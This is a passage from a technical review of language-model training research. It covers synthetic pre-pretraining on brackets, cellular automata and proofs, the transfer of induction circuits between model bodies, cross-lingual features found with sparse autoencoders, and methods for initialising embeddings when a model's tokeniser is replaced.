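The grid also gives a rough idea of how much resetting the embeddings hurts a model. An English donor that had trained on 100 million words and then on 10 million more with new embeddings reached a perplexity of 137.5, while a model that trained on 100 million words without a reset reached 46.6. Their tokenisers differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the gap is too wide for that to explain. A model can't use most of what it learned from 100 million words until its new embeddings have had a good deal of training.

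### Brackets in place of text

Interest in synthetic data grew after Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025) reported in *Between Circuits and Chomsky* that brackets could replace a much larger amount of text. They argued that good first-stage data should have the hierarchical structure of language and follow rules that transformers can learn and apply to longer sequences. Shuffle Dyck, a bracket language, meets both conditions.

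The largest model in the study, Pythia-1B, was first trained on 1.63 billion tokens of web text alone. When training began with about 30 million tokens of brackets, the model reached the same final loss with 1.10 billion tokens in total, 33% fewer. *Rethinking Pre-Pretraining* (Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2026) describes the same result as a reduction of about 2% in perplexity. Both figures are right, because loss falls slowly late in training and a small difference in loss, whether from real improvement or noise, corresponds to many tokens.

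The smaller experiments with a 160-million-parameter model are more informative because they include controls. Each first stage in the table lasted 500 steps, except for nested brackets, which did best with about 1,000. The second stage was 10,000 steps of web text.

| First-stage data | Final loss on web text |
|---|---|
| None | 3.780 |
| Shuffle Dyck | 3.741 |
| Nested brackets | 3.743 |
| More of the same web text | 3.754 |
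| Random strings, then an exact copy | 3.792 |
| Random numbers | 3.798 |

Not every kind of sequence helps, since training first on random numbers made the model worse. But two thirds of the gain from brackets also appeared when the first stage was more web text. By Hu and colleagues' measure, each step of this extra text replaced 6.65 steps of the main run, compared with 7.15 for brackets. One step of web text can't contain six times as much information as another, so both first stages probably help by giving the main run a better start: the weights have already moved away from their random values when the learning rate warms up again. The remaining difference between brackets and text, 0.013, is smaller than the spread between runs.

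Hu and colleagues also kept the embeddings, so token IDs that had represented brackets were reused for pieces of English words. Their results are therefore evidence about pre-pretraining as a method, but less direct evidence about how well the body transfers.

### Sorted lists, cellular automata and proofs

Others have since tried data further from language. *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used the output of simple algorithms. In one task the model reads a list and repeats it without duplicates, so "1 2 2" becomes "1 2". In others it sorts a list, merges two, or works out what remains on a stack after additions and removals. The researchers gave the models new token embeddings before the main training. With as little as 0.1 to 0.3% procedural data, models reached their usual loss with 55% of the ordinary data for web text, 67% for code and 86% for mathematics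 problems.

Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, took a more elaborate approach using cellular automata, which are grids of cells that all change at once, each according to the states of its neighbours. Their grids were 12 by 12, each cell had ten possible states, and a small neural network with random weights determined how the cells changed. They cut each grid into 36 squares of four cells, turned each square into a token, and wrote out the grids in order.

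Each sequence has its own rule. To predict the next grid, the model has to find the matching region in the previous one, 38 tokens back, and infer from the earlier grids how cells change. Lee and colleagues also discarded sequences that a file compressor could shrink to half their size or less, because these tend to be repetitive and too easy.

They then replaced the embeddings and output layer and trained the 1.6-billion-parameter models on ordinary data. The table gives the final perplexities of models whose first training stage used 164 million tokens.

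| First-stage data | Web text | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.66 | 8.11 | 1.92 |
| Cellular automata | 13.82 | 7.70 | 1.84 |
| Nested brackets | 14.36 | 7.91 | 1.85 |
| C4 (web pages) | 14.69 | 8.14 | 1.89 |
| FineWeb-Edu (educational web pages) | 14.66 | 8.16 | 1.89 |

On web text, training first on cellular automata lowered perplexity by 5.7%, while training first on real text made no difference. The second stage of these runs had 9 billion tokens, well past the point where a donor trained on text loses its advantage in Fittschen and colleagues' grid, which may explain why the result looks like the reverse of theirs. Lee and colleagues found a gain of 6% even in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 98 billion tokens. Effects on tasks were smaller. With 32 attempts allowed, the share of school mathematics problems solved rose from 36.6% to 37.9%.

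The richest synthetic data so far consists of formal proofs. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) built them from 247 rules of inference, such as "from *P* → *Q* and *P*, conclude *Q*". A program starts with a conclusion and works backwards to premises that would support it. The model receives the premises, the steps so far and the goal, and has to write the next step. After 2.5 billion tokens of this, Cheng and colleagues replaced the embeddings and output head and trained the 254-million-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of text.

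Final perplexity was 11.07 for both the model trained on proofs and the one trained on brackets, a 1% improvement on the ordinary model's 11.18. Cheng and colleagues put more weight on 17 simple language tasks, on which the model trained on proofs averaged 87.4%, the one trained on brackets 80.3% and the ordinary model 77.3%. They also report that the model trained on proofs reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens than the ordinary model.

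Three limitations weaken this evidence. Cheng and colleagues kept only tasks on which at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80%, so they excluded any task that only the ordinary model learned. Each result comes from one run. The ordinary model finished below 80%, so it either never reached that level or reached it and fell back, which means the saving of 36 billion tokens depends on how accuracy happened to fluctuate.

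### A better start for the baseline

Some random starting weights are better than others. Stern and colleagues repeated one of Lee and colleagues' experiments with a 400-million-parameter model and about 9 billion tokens of web text. At first they confirmed the result, finding that training the model on cellular automata beforehand lowered perplexity by 5.4%.

In the original setup, the entries of the new embedding table are drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, N(0, 1), while the other weights start with a standard deviation of 0.02. Stern and colleagues changed only the embedding initialization, to N(0, 0.02). The ordinary model's perplexity fell by 9.0%, a larger improvement than training on cellular automata had given, and the difference between the two models disappeared.

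They don't establish why, but a plausible reason is that the embeddings are large relative to the rest of the model. Every block adds its output to the vector passing through it, so if that vector starts out large and the block's weights are small, the block has little influence at first. A body already trained with large embeddings has had time to adjust. If this is right, pre-pretraining would partly repair a poor starting point. OLMo 2's bodies developed a similar problem as training went on, when the raw embedding vectors came to dominate what the second layer received.

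A standard deviation of 1 can work. The initialisation that worked best in Stern and colleagues' later experiments also uses it, but with different scales for the other layers and a different optimiser. Whether it works apparently depends on how it combines with those other settings.

To test whether their gains come from better-scaled weights, Lee and colleagues compared training on cellular automata with a method that gives the attention layers some of the statistics of trained ones. Training on cellular automata did better. They also point out that the gain persists throughout training. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the weights within each layer of their pre-pretrained models, which keeps the weights' sizes but destroys any structure, most of the benefit was lost.

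These are good reasons to think that the first stage leaves structure in the body. But they don't resolve Stern and colleagues' objection, because none of these tests gave the ordinary model better embeddings to start from. Jiang and colleagues' shuffling test also used two-layer models on tasks such as addition and sorting, not language. The persistence of the gains is weak evidence too, since Stern and colleagues found that, with one of the less suitable initialisations, the gains lasted at every amount of text they tried.

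They then tuned the initialisation separately for each method, in a model of 336 million parameters. Training first on brackets or cellular automata still helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the gain had disappeared at a billion tokens. This agrees well with Fittschen and colleagues, whose donors had also lost nearly all their advantage by 100 million words, or about 141 million tokens.

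### Equal compute

In those comparisons, the pre-pretrained model gets extra training. Stern and colleagues also fixed the total amount of computation and diverted 1, 5 or 10% of it from text to a first stage. They did so in three situations:

- **Scarce text.** The model has 100 million tokens of text and may repeat them.
- **Plentiful text.** The model never runs out, and the best model size is chosen separately for each method and budget.
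- **Very long training.** A model of 881 million parameters trains on 50 billion tokens, about twelve times the amount that would be optimal for its compute.

On held-out text, using synthetic data never beat using the whole training budget for real text. When text was scarce, every share of synthetic data made the result worse. In the longest runs, the differences were very small. The few gains on tasks came at the smallest budgets. For example, a synthetic corpus about looking up values raised the average score over 22 tasks from 0.088 to as much as 0.108, but a first stage of ordinary web pages raised it to 0.106.

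Earlier researchers did count the training done in the first stage. Hu and colleagues' 1.10 billion tokens include the brackets, and Lee and colleagues include the automata when they report that training is up to 1.6 times as fast. Synthetic stages are so short that counting them makes little difference if the gains are close to those reported. Stern and colleagues disagree with the earlier work mainly about how good a model trained only on text can be, and they tuned their text-only model more thoroughly. They also took advice from Hu, Lee and Han on how best to use brackets and automata, which makes it less likely that they tested the synthetic methods poorly.

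Stern and colleagues tested a fairly mild form of scarcity. By the usual rule of thumb for training compute, their budget allows about three passes through the 100 million tokens, and they cite earlier work in which up to four passes were almost as good as fresh text. A language with 10 million words would require dozens of passes to use up the same budget, and synthetic data might compare better there. To stay within 100 million tokens, they also left real text out of the first stage in this setting, so they didn't test the case that matters most for a small language, a donor trained on a large one. Fittschen and colleagues' gains of 35 to 37% from German and Turkish suggest that such a donor could help, though their random-start model saw its 10 million words only once, and repeating them would have narrowed the gap.

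Stern and colleagues also measured whether the model kept its first-stage skills during text training. They used one vocabulary throughout so that the model could still process brackets and automata later. Its predictions on the synthetic data got worse as soon as text training began. The same happened with code, even though many code tokens also occur in ordinary text. When they instead mixed 5% of synthetic data or code into every batch, the model kept improving on that data, but its predictions of ordinary text were not clearly better. These results suggest that a separate first stage is a poor way to teach a skill the finished model should have, although a model that has forgotten how to predict brackets can still use some of the machinery it built for them.

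### Repeated runs and larger models

Most of the positive results come from English and from one or a few runs. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) repeated Hu and colleagues' experiment in Albanian, Czech, Danish, Dutch, English and Finnish, with three model sizes, two tokenisers and three seeds for each setup. They used nested and crossing brackets, with 64 or 128 bracket types.

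For the smallest models, this gives 48 combinations of language, tokeniser and bracket type. Pre-pretraining reduced the number of tokens needed in all three runs for 20 combinations, increased it in all three for 6, and gave mixed results for 22. If each run were a coin toss, we would expect about 6 combinations with three reductions and about 6 with three increases. The effect therefore seems real, although the combinations share baseline runs and so are not independent. It is also too unreliable to judge from a single run.

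The tokeniser made a large difference. With Llama's, 15 of 24 combinations gained every time, while with Gemma's, 5 gained and 5 lost, which is close to chance. Riazhskykh and colleagues wrote each bracket as a number, and Gemma's tokeniser splits numbers into digits, so a closing bracket such as "209" became three tokens. The models probably spent part of the first stage learning to put digits together. English gained in 7 of its 8 combinations, more than any other language, so earlier work's focus on English may have made the method look more dependable than it is.

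Riazhskykh and colleagues also tested whether crossing brackets prepare a model for crossing grammatical dependencies. If so, languages with many of these dependencies should benefit most, but the study found no such pattern, and almost no relation between the benefit and any of more than 20 other linguistic properties.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from larger models. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters, mostly on 21 billion tokens. A first stage of Shuffle Dyck raised the average score on ten tasks by 0.8 points at 500 million parameters, 1.4 at 1 billion and 1.3 at 3 billion, while an equally long first stage of ordinary text changed it by between −0.2 and +0.4.

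They extended two pairs of runs at 3 billion parameters to 100 billion tokens, and the gains were still 1.2 and 1.6 points at the end. In one pair, the pre-pretrained model scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the ordinary one scored 62.0 after 84 billion. A first stage of about one billion tokens therefore saved at least 21 billion tokens. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain was 0.6 points.

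Grammar scores didn't improve consistently, but the models got better at repeating a list of words from earlier in a passage. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that a good first stage teaches a model to retrieve information from a particular earlier position. This would explain why cellular automata, which have no grammar, work about as well as brackets. Their conclusion fits less well with Hu and colleagues' copying task, which also requires retrieval from an exact position but made the model worse.

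Removing duplicates was among the most useful tasks in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but it lowered the average by 7.2 points in Yamaguchi and colleagues'. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that the task only requires remembering which tokens have appeared, not where, but that can't explain why it helped in the earlier experiments. The amount of training may be a better explanation. Jiang and colleagues used a small fraction of a percent of the total, while Yamaguchi and colleagues used about 5%, and Hu and colleagues had found that too long a first stage does harm. Yamaguchi and colleagues also appear to have kept the embeddings, whereas Jiang and colleagues replaced them.

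These results are hard to reconcile with those of Stern and colleagues, who found no gain from brackets or automata in either loss or task scores at similar sizes, with 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens. Yamaguchi and colleagues report task scores rather than loss, and they used one initialisation throughout. They ran nearly all their settings only once, and their error margins describe how scores varied within a run, not between runs. They did repeat the 3-billion-parameter comparison on one dataset with three seeds. Repeating that comparison with several initialisations, and measuring loss as well as task scores, would show whether large models gain from brackets themselves or from a correction to their initialisation.

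## What inside the body carries over

The dispute over pre-pretraining leaves open whether a donor passes on anything specific or only weights that are easier to train. Researchers have tested this, mostly in small models, by transplanting parts of a trained body into an untrained model to see which parts carry the benefit. In larger models, they have instead looked for parts that several languages share within finished multilingual models, but those models learned all their languages together.

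### How a model completes "a b c a b"

Fittschen and colleagues traced the head start of their English donor to an induction circuit. Given "a b c a b", a model should predict c, because c followed b the last time. The circuit does this in two steps:

1. In an early block, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the current vector. The vector for c now also carries the mark "preceded by b".
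2. In a later block, an induction head at the final b attends to the position with the mark "preceded by b" and copies the token it finds there, c, to the output.

Nothing in these steps depends on what the tokens mean, so the circuit can work with a new vocabulary.

This also makes the circuit easy to detect. Fittschen and colleagues fed their models 128 random tokens, then the same 128 tokens again. For each token in the repeat, they measured how much attention a head gave to the token that had followed its first occurrence. This score is about 0.006 in an untrained model, and they counted any head above 0.3 as an induction head. The model with the English donor's body had its largest lead over the randomly started model when it was the only one with induction heads. Most of that lead disappeared as the randomly started model formed its own, between about 15 and 30 million words.

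The donor's circuit also stayed in place. Fittschen and colleagues trained the same English donor body three times, with different embeddings, tokenisers and data order. The induction heads were in nearly the same places each time (an average overlap of 0.83, where 1 means identical), and the heads shared by all three runs were the donor's own. Three runs from one random body shared no induction heads.

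### Grafting the circuit and redrawing it

A circuit that appears at the same time as the benefit may not be its cause, so Fittschen and colleagues changed the weights directly. They copied parts of the English donor into an otherwise random model. They also did the reverse, randomizing the same parts of the donor and keeping the rest. The table shows how much of the full donor's gain each model had after training on 30 million words of English.

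| Parts (% of the donor's gain) | Grafted into a random model | Redrawn in the donor |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 14 | 30 |
| Layer 0 and two previous-token heads | 64 | 28 |
| Layer 0 and four induction heads | 39 | 14 |
| Layer 0 and all six of these heads | 79 | 6 |
| Layer 0 and six random heads | 37 | 28 |
| The six circuit heads without layer 0 | 15 | 59 |
| Six random heads without layer 0 | −12 | 97 |

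Layer 0, the first block of the body, and the six circuit heads together recover 79% of the gain, and redrawing these parts leaves only 6%. With six heads picked at random from the same layers instead of the circuit heads, recovery falls to 37%. That is still 23 points more than layer 0 recovers alone, so trained heads seem to help even outside the circuit.

Whether the previous-token heads or the induction heads matter more depends on whether they are added or redrawn. Adding the previous-token heads to layer 0 gains 50 points, while adding the induction heads gains 25. But redrawing the induction heads in an otherwise intact donor loses 29 points, compared with 13 for the previous-token heads, perhaps because a model can rebuild the two previous-token heads sooner than the four induction heads.

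Layer 0 is indispensable because its feed-forward layer adds the same constant vector at every position. A head needs such a signal to attend one position back whatever the tokens are. When Fittschen and colleagues set the feed-forward layer's output to zero, the score of one previous-token head fell from 0.99 to 0.03, and that of an induction head from 0.70 to 0.03. When they replaced the output with its average, the scores were 1.00 and 0.80.

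### A circuit written by hand

If the circuit helps because of its function, an untrained circuit should help just as much. Fittschen and colleagues wrote one into a model with random weights, using measurements from the donor as a guide but copying none of its weights. Three heads in layer 0 copy each token's identity into a reserved part of its vector, and the feed-forward layer adds the constant. Two previous-token heads and four induction heads then carry out the steps described above.

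The previous-token heads rely on the model's rotary position embeddings. The match between two vectors, a query and a key, determines how much attention one position gives another. Rotary embeddings split each of these vectors into 32 pairs of numbers and rotate every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, some pairs quickly and others slowly. If the query and key are the same for all tokens, the attention score depends only on the distance Δ between the positions:

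score(Δ) = Σₚ *A*ₚ cos(θₚΔ − φₚ),

where θₚ is the speed of pair *p*, *A*ₚ its strength and φₚ an offset that the weights control. For the eight fastest pairs, Fittschen and colleagues set φₚ = θₚ. Each term then becomes *A*ₚ cos(θₚ(Δ − 1)), which is largest at a distance of one. The twelve slowest pairs hardly rotate over short distances, so they can subtract a nearly constant amount, chosen to cancel the fast pairs' score at a distance of two. The result is positive one position back, zero two positions back and negative beyond that. The induction heads use the slow pairs for matching, because they have to recognise a token wherever it occurred.

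After 30 million words, the model with the hand-built circuit had a perplexity of 70.5, compared with 70.9 for the full donor and 88.4 for a random start. The hand-built circuit therefore gave 102% of the donor's improvement over the random start.

The hand-built circuit contains no English words or grammar, so whatever else the donor had learned about English made no measurable difference at this point. Better-scaled weights can't explain the result either, because Fittschen and colleagues kept the new weights at the scale of the random ones. This is strong evidence that a computation was transferred and that knowledge of English was not needed. The donor's body may still have contained knowledge of English that the new embeddings couldn't use, like the re-embedded English body of Artetxe and colleagues.

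The other donors are harder to explain. The one trained on part-of-speech tags also formed induction heads and passed them on in stable positions, but its lead peaked at about 17%, against 30% for the English donor. Perhaps a circuit that learned to match a few dozen tags is worse at telling thousands of tokens apart. The German and Turkish donors also gained less than the English one at 30 million words, but of these three, Fittschen and colleagues examined the internals of only the English donor.

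They also did so in only one small model design, at one point in training. Larger or longer-trained bodies may pass on more than this circuit, which completes only short, exact repeats. The circuit also can't explain why the bracket donor still had a small lead at 300 million words, since that donor had formed no induction heads before it was trained on English.

### Attention layers and feed-forward layers

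Two related studies transferred one type of layer at a time. In *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning*, Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained tiny models (two blocks of four heads each) on simple procedures, then tested them on retrieval. The model reads 30 pairs of a marker and a value, then one of the markers again, and must give the matching value. This is the "a b c a b" pattern on a larger scale, so an induction circuit is just what the task needs. Jiang and colleagues extended the comparison to more procedures, with ten runs for each.

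| First-stage task (retrieval accuracy, %) | Whole model | Attention only | Feed-forward only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy a list | 18.8 | 99.0 | 7.0 |
| Reverse a list | 33.3 | 98.6 | 7.3 |
| Track a stack | 55.2 | 98.9 | 7.1 |
| Remove duplicates | 18.9 | 88.9 | 8.3 |
| Nested brackets, four kinds | 98.3 | 11.6 | 8.7 |

Starting from random weights gives 11.3%. Transferring only the attention layers from a model trained on copying gives 99.0%, while transferring the whole model gives just 18.8%. Shinnick and colleagues conclude that the feed-forward layers had learned things specific to copying that interfered with transfer.

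The feed-forward layers may have been the obstacle, but the embeddings differed too. With attention-only transfer, the models started from random embeddings. With whole-model transfer, they started from the old embeddings or, if the vocabularies didn't match, gave every token the average of the old vectors. Heads that match tokens by identity can't distinguish tokens with identical vectors until training makes those vectors differ. The models trained on nested brackets still reached 98.3% by whole-model transfer, so such a start doesn't always prevent success. Transferring the attention and feed-forward layers with random embeddings would show whether the feed-forward layers or the embeddings were the obstacle.

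With nested brackets, by contrast, neither type of layer helps without the rest of the model. Training on four kinds of crossing brackets didn't help at all (7.3%), which fits Fittschen and colleagues' finding that their donor model, also trained on crossing brackets, formed no induction heads.

Jiang and colleagues traced the benefit to individual heads. They measured how widely each head spreads its attention by the entropy −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is the share of attention that goes to token *i*. Transferring only the three most concentrated of the eight heads worked at least as well as transferring all of them. Transferring the three most diffuse heads worked about as well as transferring none. Forcing heads in an untrained model to concentrate their attention did not produce the same benefit, so it matters what the heads attend to. However, Jiang and colleagues picked the heads after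 fine-tuning, when they could see which had become concentrated.

Useful parts can come from different models. Shinnick and colleagues combined the attention layers of a model trained to remove duplicates with the feed-forward layers of one trained on a cellular automaton. The combination averaged 89% across retrieval, sorting and two kinds of addition, compared with 81% for the duplicate-removal attention layers alone and 57% for a random start.

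Feed-forward layers mattered more on natural language when Jiang and colleagues repeated the comparison with GPT-2-sized models on larger datasets. Transferring only the feed-forward layers worked best for encyclopedia and web text, transferring only the attention layers worked best for Java code without documentation, and transferring the whole body worked best for documented code and mathematics problems. On web text, models given only a donor's feed-forward layers matched an ordinary model's loss with 42% of the usual text, while models given the whole body needed 55%.

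This seems to contradict Fittschen and colleagues, whose circuit consists largely of attention heads, but timing probably explains the difference. Jiang and colleagues trained on 655 million tokens of web text. By that point an ordinary model has long since formed its own induction circuit, so a ready-made one no longer gives an advantage. The contribution of the feed-forward layers is less clear. Researchers usually think these layers store facts, but lists of random symbols contain none. Better-scaled weights could still explain the layers' contribution, since the shuffling test covered only the tiny models.

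### Pruning the heads that brackets don't need

Hu and colleagues tested whether a model trained first on brackets and then on English still uses the attention heads it relied on for brackets. After the bracket stage, they searched for the half of the heads that the model most needed to predict brackets. After training the whole model on web text, they switched off the other half by replacing each head's output with its average. The model predicted text and judged grammaticality better with the bracket heads than with a random half or the other half. It did worse than the full model, so the other heads had also become useful.

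Switching off those other heads harmed the model's judgements about word forms more than its judgements about syntax and meaning. Hu and colleagues infer that the bracket heads mostly handle syntax. But bracket training had also improved judgements about word forms, so its benefits extended beyond the bracket heads.

The pruning test shows that the bracket heads remain in use, but not that they still do the same thing or that they are the reason the model learned English faster. A head that starts with well-developed weights may stay important simply because training builds on what is already there. The bracket heads probably don't perform induction, since Fittschen and colleagues' bracket donor passed on only one previous-token head and no induction heads.

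### Features and heads that languages share

Grafting requires training a model many times, which takes too much compute for large models. Researchers instead examine which parts of the model respond to the same content in different languages. A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many studies use a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to express each of the model's internal vectors as a sum of a few directions from a very large set. Each direction is called a feature, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as smallness or text in French.

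Anthropic researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages. In each language, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness activated a feature for largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question. When the researchers replaced the oppositeness features with synonymy features from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym in each language, so the shared features affect the answer. The proportion of features shared between languages was also more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

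How much languages share inside a model depends on the layer. *Cross-Lingual Generalization and Compression* (2025) identified the neurons in BLOOM-560M, a small multilingual model, that respond most strongly to particular concepts in each language. The overlap between languages developed mainly in layers 10 to 17 and grew during training. It fell again in the final layers, where the model has to choose words in a particular language. Neurons in the early layers were also specific to concepts, but this specificity seems to come from particular word pieces, and those neurons overlapped little between languages. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) found that features that respond to toxic text also overlapped most in the middle layers, and somewhat more in a model with 8 billion parameters than in one with 1.7 billion.

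A model's middle layers can form representations shared across languages without relying on English. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) retrained models on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations even without English or any other dominant language. It also switched the language of a model's output by changing a small set of features in the final layers. English can still have a special role in models trained mostly on it. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the shared features for largeness tended to have a stronger direct effect on the English word than on words in other languages.

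Grammar is a stricter test than vocabulary because languages differ in which rules they have. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) used activation patching to look for the attention heads that make a verb agree with its subject in 29 languages and six models. For example, if the prompt asks for the present tense of "speak" after "I", the researchers replace one head's output with its output when the subject is "she". If the prediction shifts towards "speaks", the head carries information about the subject. Repeating this for every head gives a map of the ones that matter, and the researchers can then correlate two languages' maps within the same model.

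The maps were clearly similar across the 24 languages whose verbs change with the subject, and not only between close relatives. They were much less similar to the maps for four languages whose verbs didn't change in the tested forms. English, which marks only the third person singular, resembled the first group more in that form than in the others. Gidi and colleagues used the same type of prompt in every language, which could make the maps look alike, but this can't easily explain why the maps for the four languages were different.

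Gidi and colleagues also report that heads important in two languages divide their attention in similar ways, with a similarity of about 0.93. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because most heads would look alike by this measure. It distinguishes only three targets (the pronoun, the infinitive and everything else), and "everything else" received around 70% of the attention. The study covered only attention heads, in artificial prompts that the model had answered correctly. Feed-forward layers may handle agreement differently across languages.

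### Features specific to one language

The same models also contain parts that serve one language. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues, 2025) searched for them in Llama 3.2 1B with text in 15 languages. To count as specific to French, for example, a feature had to be active on more than 10% of French tokens and in at least 98% of French passages, and less than half as often in any other language. Of about two million features, 540 qualified as specific to a language, mostly in the middle to late layers. Suppressing the features for one language raised perplexity mainly in that language, so the model relies on them.

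The threshold excludes any feature that is active only occasionally, including language-specific ones such as a feature for a particular French idiom. These numbers therefore don't show that almost everything in the model is shared.

Counts of shared features need the same caution. Andrylie and colleagues found that features common to at least nine languages were concentrated in the early to middle layers, somewhat earlier than the overlap other studies report. But a very frequent feature that is active in most languages may respond to something as simple as punctuation. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found such features when it compared the ten that mattered most for agreement in several languages in BLOOM. Hindi shared fewer of these features with the other languages, and most of those it did share detect punctuation or brackets. The paper suggests that Hindi and Arabic may keep their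 own representations, at least in the one middle layer it examined.

### Sharing in one model and transfer between models

Both the grafts and the multilingual studies indicate that a body can contain computations that don't depend on a particular vocabulary. The multilingual studies mostly place language-specific processing near the two ends of the model, yet the English donor's head start depended heavily on its first block. These findings are compatible because a layer can have many features for particular languages and still contain something worth transferring. The donor's first block supplied a copy of each token's identity and a constant, which are useful in any language.

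Sharing within one multilingual model is poor evidence that a body trained on one language would transfer to another. A model that learns dozens of languages has limited capacity, so it uses the same heads for agreement in Spanish and Russian. A body trained only on Spanish doesn't need to share heads between languages, and its agreement heads may depend on details of the Spanish vectors. Even joint training doesn't guarantee sharing. Gaber and colleagues trained models on two clones of English together, and the models could hardly use facts from one in the other.

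Models that learned their languages separately are more relevant. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 finding by Zhang and others that monolingual models in two languages formed overlapping circuits for completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". It also cites earlier evidence that researchers can align the representations such models learn, but describes shared structure in separately trained models as underexplored. Completing the example sentence depends on noticing that "John" appears twice, which is closer to token matching than to shared meaning. Two models may also form the same kind of circuit but be unable to run on each other's embeddings.

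Faster learning of a new language also doesn't show that the body represents words with the same meaning, such as "water" and "Wasser", in the same way. The speedup can come from an induction circuit, which works just as well on random tokens.

To connect the two lines of research, researchers could locate the agreement heads in a model trained only on Spanish, graft them into a randomly initialized model together with the early layers they depend on, and train that model on Italian or Swedish with new embeddings. Induction heads should help in both languages. If the agreement heads carry grammar that works beyond Spanish, they should help further in Italian, where verbs also change with the subject, but little or not at all in Swedish, where verbs don't.

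## Replacing the vocabulary of a trained model

Developers adapting a released model to a new language or profession usually start with a trained body and a tokeniser fitted to other text. Such a tokeniser can represent any word, but often only by splitting it into fragments. GPT-2's tokeniser splits "bronchovasculature", a word from radiology reports, into seven tokens (b-ron-ch-ov-as-cul-ature). *Specialised or Generic?* (Warr, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares it with a tokeniser fitted to medical abstracts, which needs two tokens, and one fitted to radiology reports, which needs one.

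A model has to run seven times to write the word in seven tokens, and the word takes up seven positions in its context window. Errors also accumulate. If the model picks each token correctly with a probability of 0.95, it completes the word only about 70% of the time.

Text also takes more tokens when the tokeniser was built for another language. Ociepa, Flis and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Polish Language Modeling through Tokenizer Optimization*, counted 747 tokens in the preamble of the Polish constitution with the tokeniser of Bielik, an open Polish model built on Mistral 7B. A Polish tokeniser of about the same size needed 375. On the official English translation, the Polish tokeniser needed 631 tokens and Bielik's needed 408.

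A larger vocabulary avoids most of this trade-off, but each token takes longer to generate. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, doubled the vocabulary of LFM2, an 8-billion-parameter model for phones and laptops, to about 128,000 tokens. Thai text then needed only a quarter as many tokens, but the larger output table made the model produce 7 to 9% fewer tokens per second. They estimate that the expanded model writes Thai about 3.6 times as fast as before and English up to 9% more slowly.

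### Ways to start the new vectors

Every new token needs a vector, or two if the input and output tables are separate. *TokAlign++* (2026) divides setting these vectors into two steps, choosing starting values and then training them. "Zero-shot" transfer skips the training.

Developers can give new tokens random vectors, which ignores the old embedding table, or the mean of all the old vectors plus a little noise. They can also copy the vector of any token that occurs in both vocabularies, such as digits, punctuation and many names. For the remaining tokens, the simplest informed method is to split each one with the old tokeniser and average the vectors of the pieces.

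Other methods match new tokens to old ones with similar meanings. *Model-Aware Tokenizer Transfer* (Haltiuk and Smywiński-Pohl, 2025) describes the main ones. WECHSEL trains static word vectors for both languages, uses a bilingual dictionary to find the old tokens closest to each new one, and averages those tokens' embeddings. FOCUS needs no dictionary. It trains static vectors on text in the new language, split by the new tokeniser, and uses them to build each new token's embedding from those of the tokens that both vocabularies share. Trans-tokenisation derives a token-level dictionary from translated sentences, much as Tran did for BERT.

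All the similarity methods end with a weighted average. Suppose the new token is the Hindi word for "home", and its similarities to the old tokens "home", "house" and "hush" are 0.9, 0.7 and 0.1. FOCUS converts similarities to weights with a function called sparsemax. It subtracts the same threshold from each similarity and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the threshold so that the weights add up to one. Here the threshold is 0.3 and the weights are 0.6, 0.4 and 0. If the three old vectors are (2, 1), (1, 3) and (−4, 0), the new one is

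0.6 × (2, 1) + 0.4 × (1, 3) + 0 × (−4, 0) = (1.6, 1.8).

Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. It would give "hush" a weight of 0.20 and move the result to (0.45, 1.52), away from both useful words.

These averages have the same weakness as the mapped word vectors that Artetxe and colleagues tested, because they are computed without checking whether the body can use them. Zero-shot tokeniser transfer, which Benjamin Minixhofer and others introduced in 2024, adds that check by training a second network to predict embeddings for a given language model. Each training step samples a different tokeniser, uses the network to predict vectors for its tokens, and updates the network to reduce the language model's prediction errors. The trained network can then supply vectors for many tokenisers. However, training it requires passes through the whole language model at every step, which is hard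 to justify for a single new vocabulary.

### A multilingual body with random new vectors

Downey, Blevins and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Structure Matters*, gave the multilingual XLM-R a new vocabulary of 32,770 tokens for each of eight languages. They trained each version for 100,000 steps, either keeping the body frozen throughout or unfreezing it after the first 10,000 steps. Then they fine-tuned each version to label parts of speech and to recognise names. The table gives averages over the languages.

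| New embeddings | Parts of speech, frozen | Parts of speech, updated | Names, frozen | Names, updated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 59.2 | 72.4 | 28.3 | 63.7 |
| Shared tokens copied, others random | 75.9 | 80.9 | 74.3 | 81.9 |
| Random, but matched to the token's script | 67.6 | 86.9 | 74.6 | 85.9 |
| Matched to script and place in word, shared tokens copied | 82.5 | 91.3 | 86.1 | 89.6 |
| FOCUS | 84.8 | 91.7 | 89.0 | 91.0 |

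With its original vocabulary and no further training, XLM-R scored 86.4 on parts of speech and 90.5 on names. When given random new embeddings and a frozen body, it scored 27 points lower on parts of speech and 62 points lower on names.

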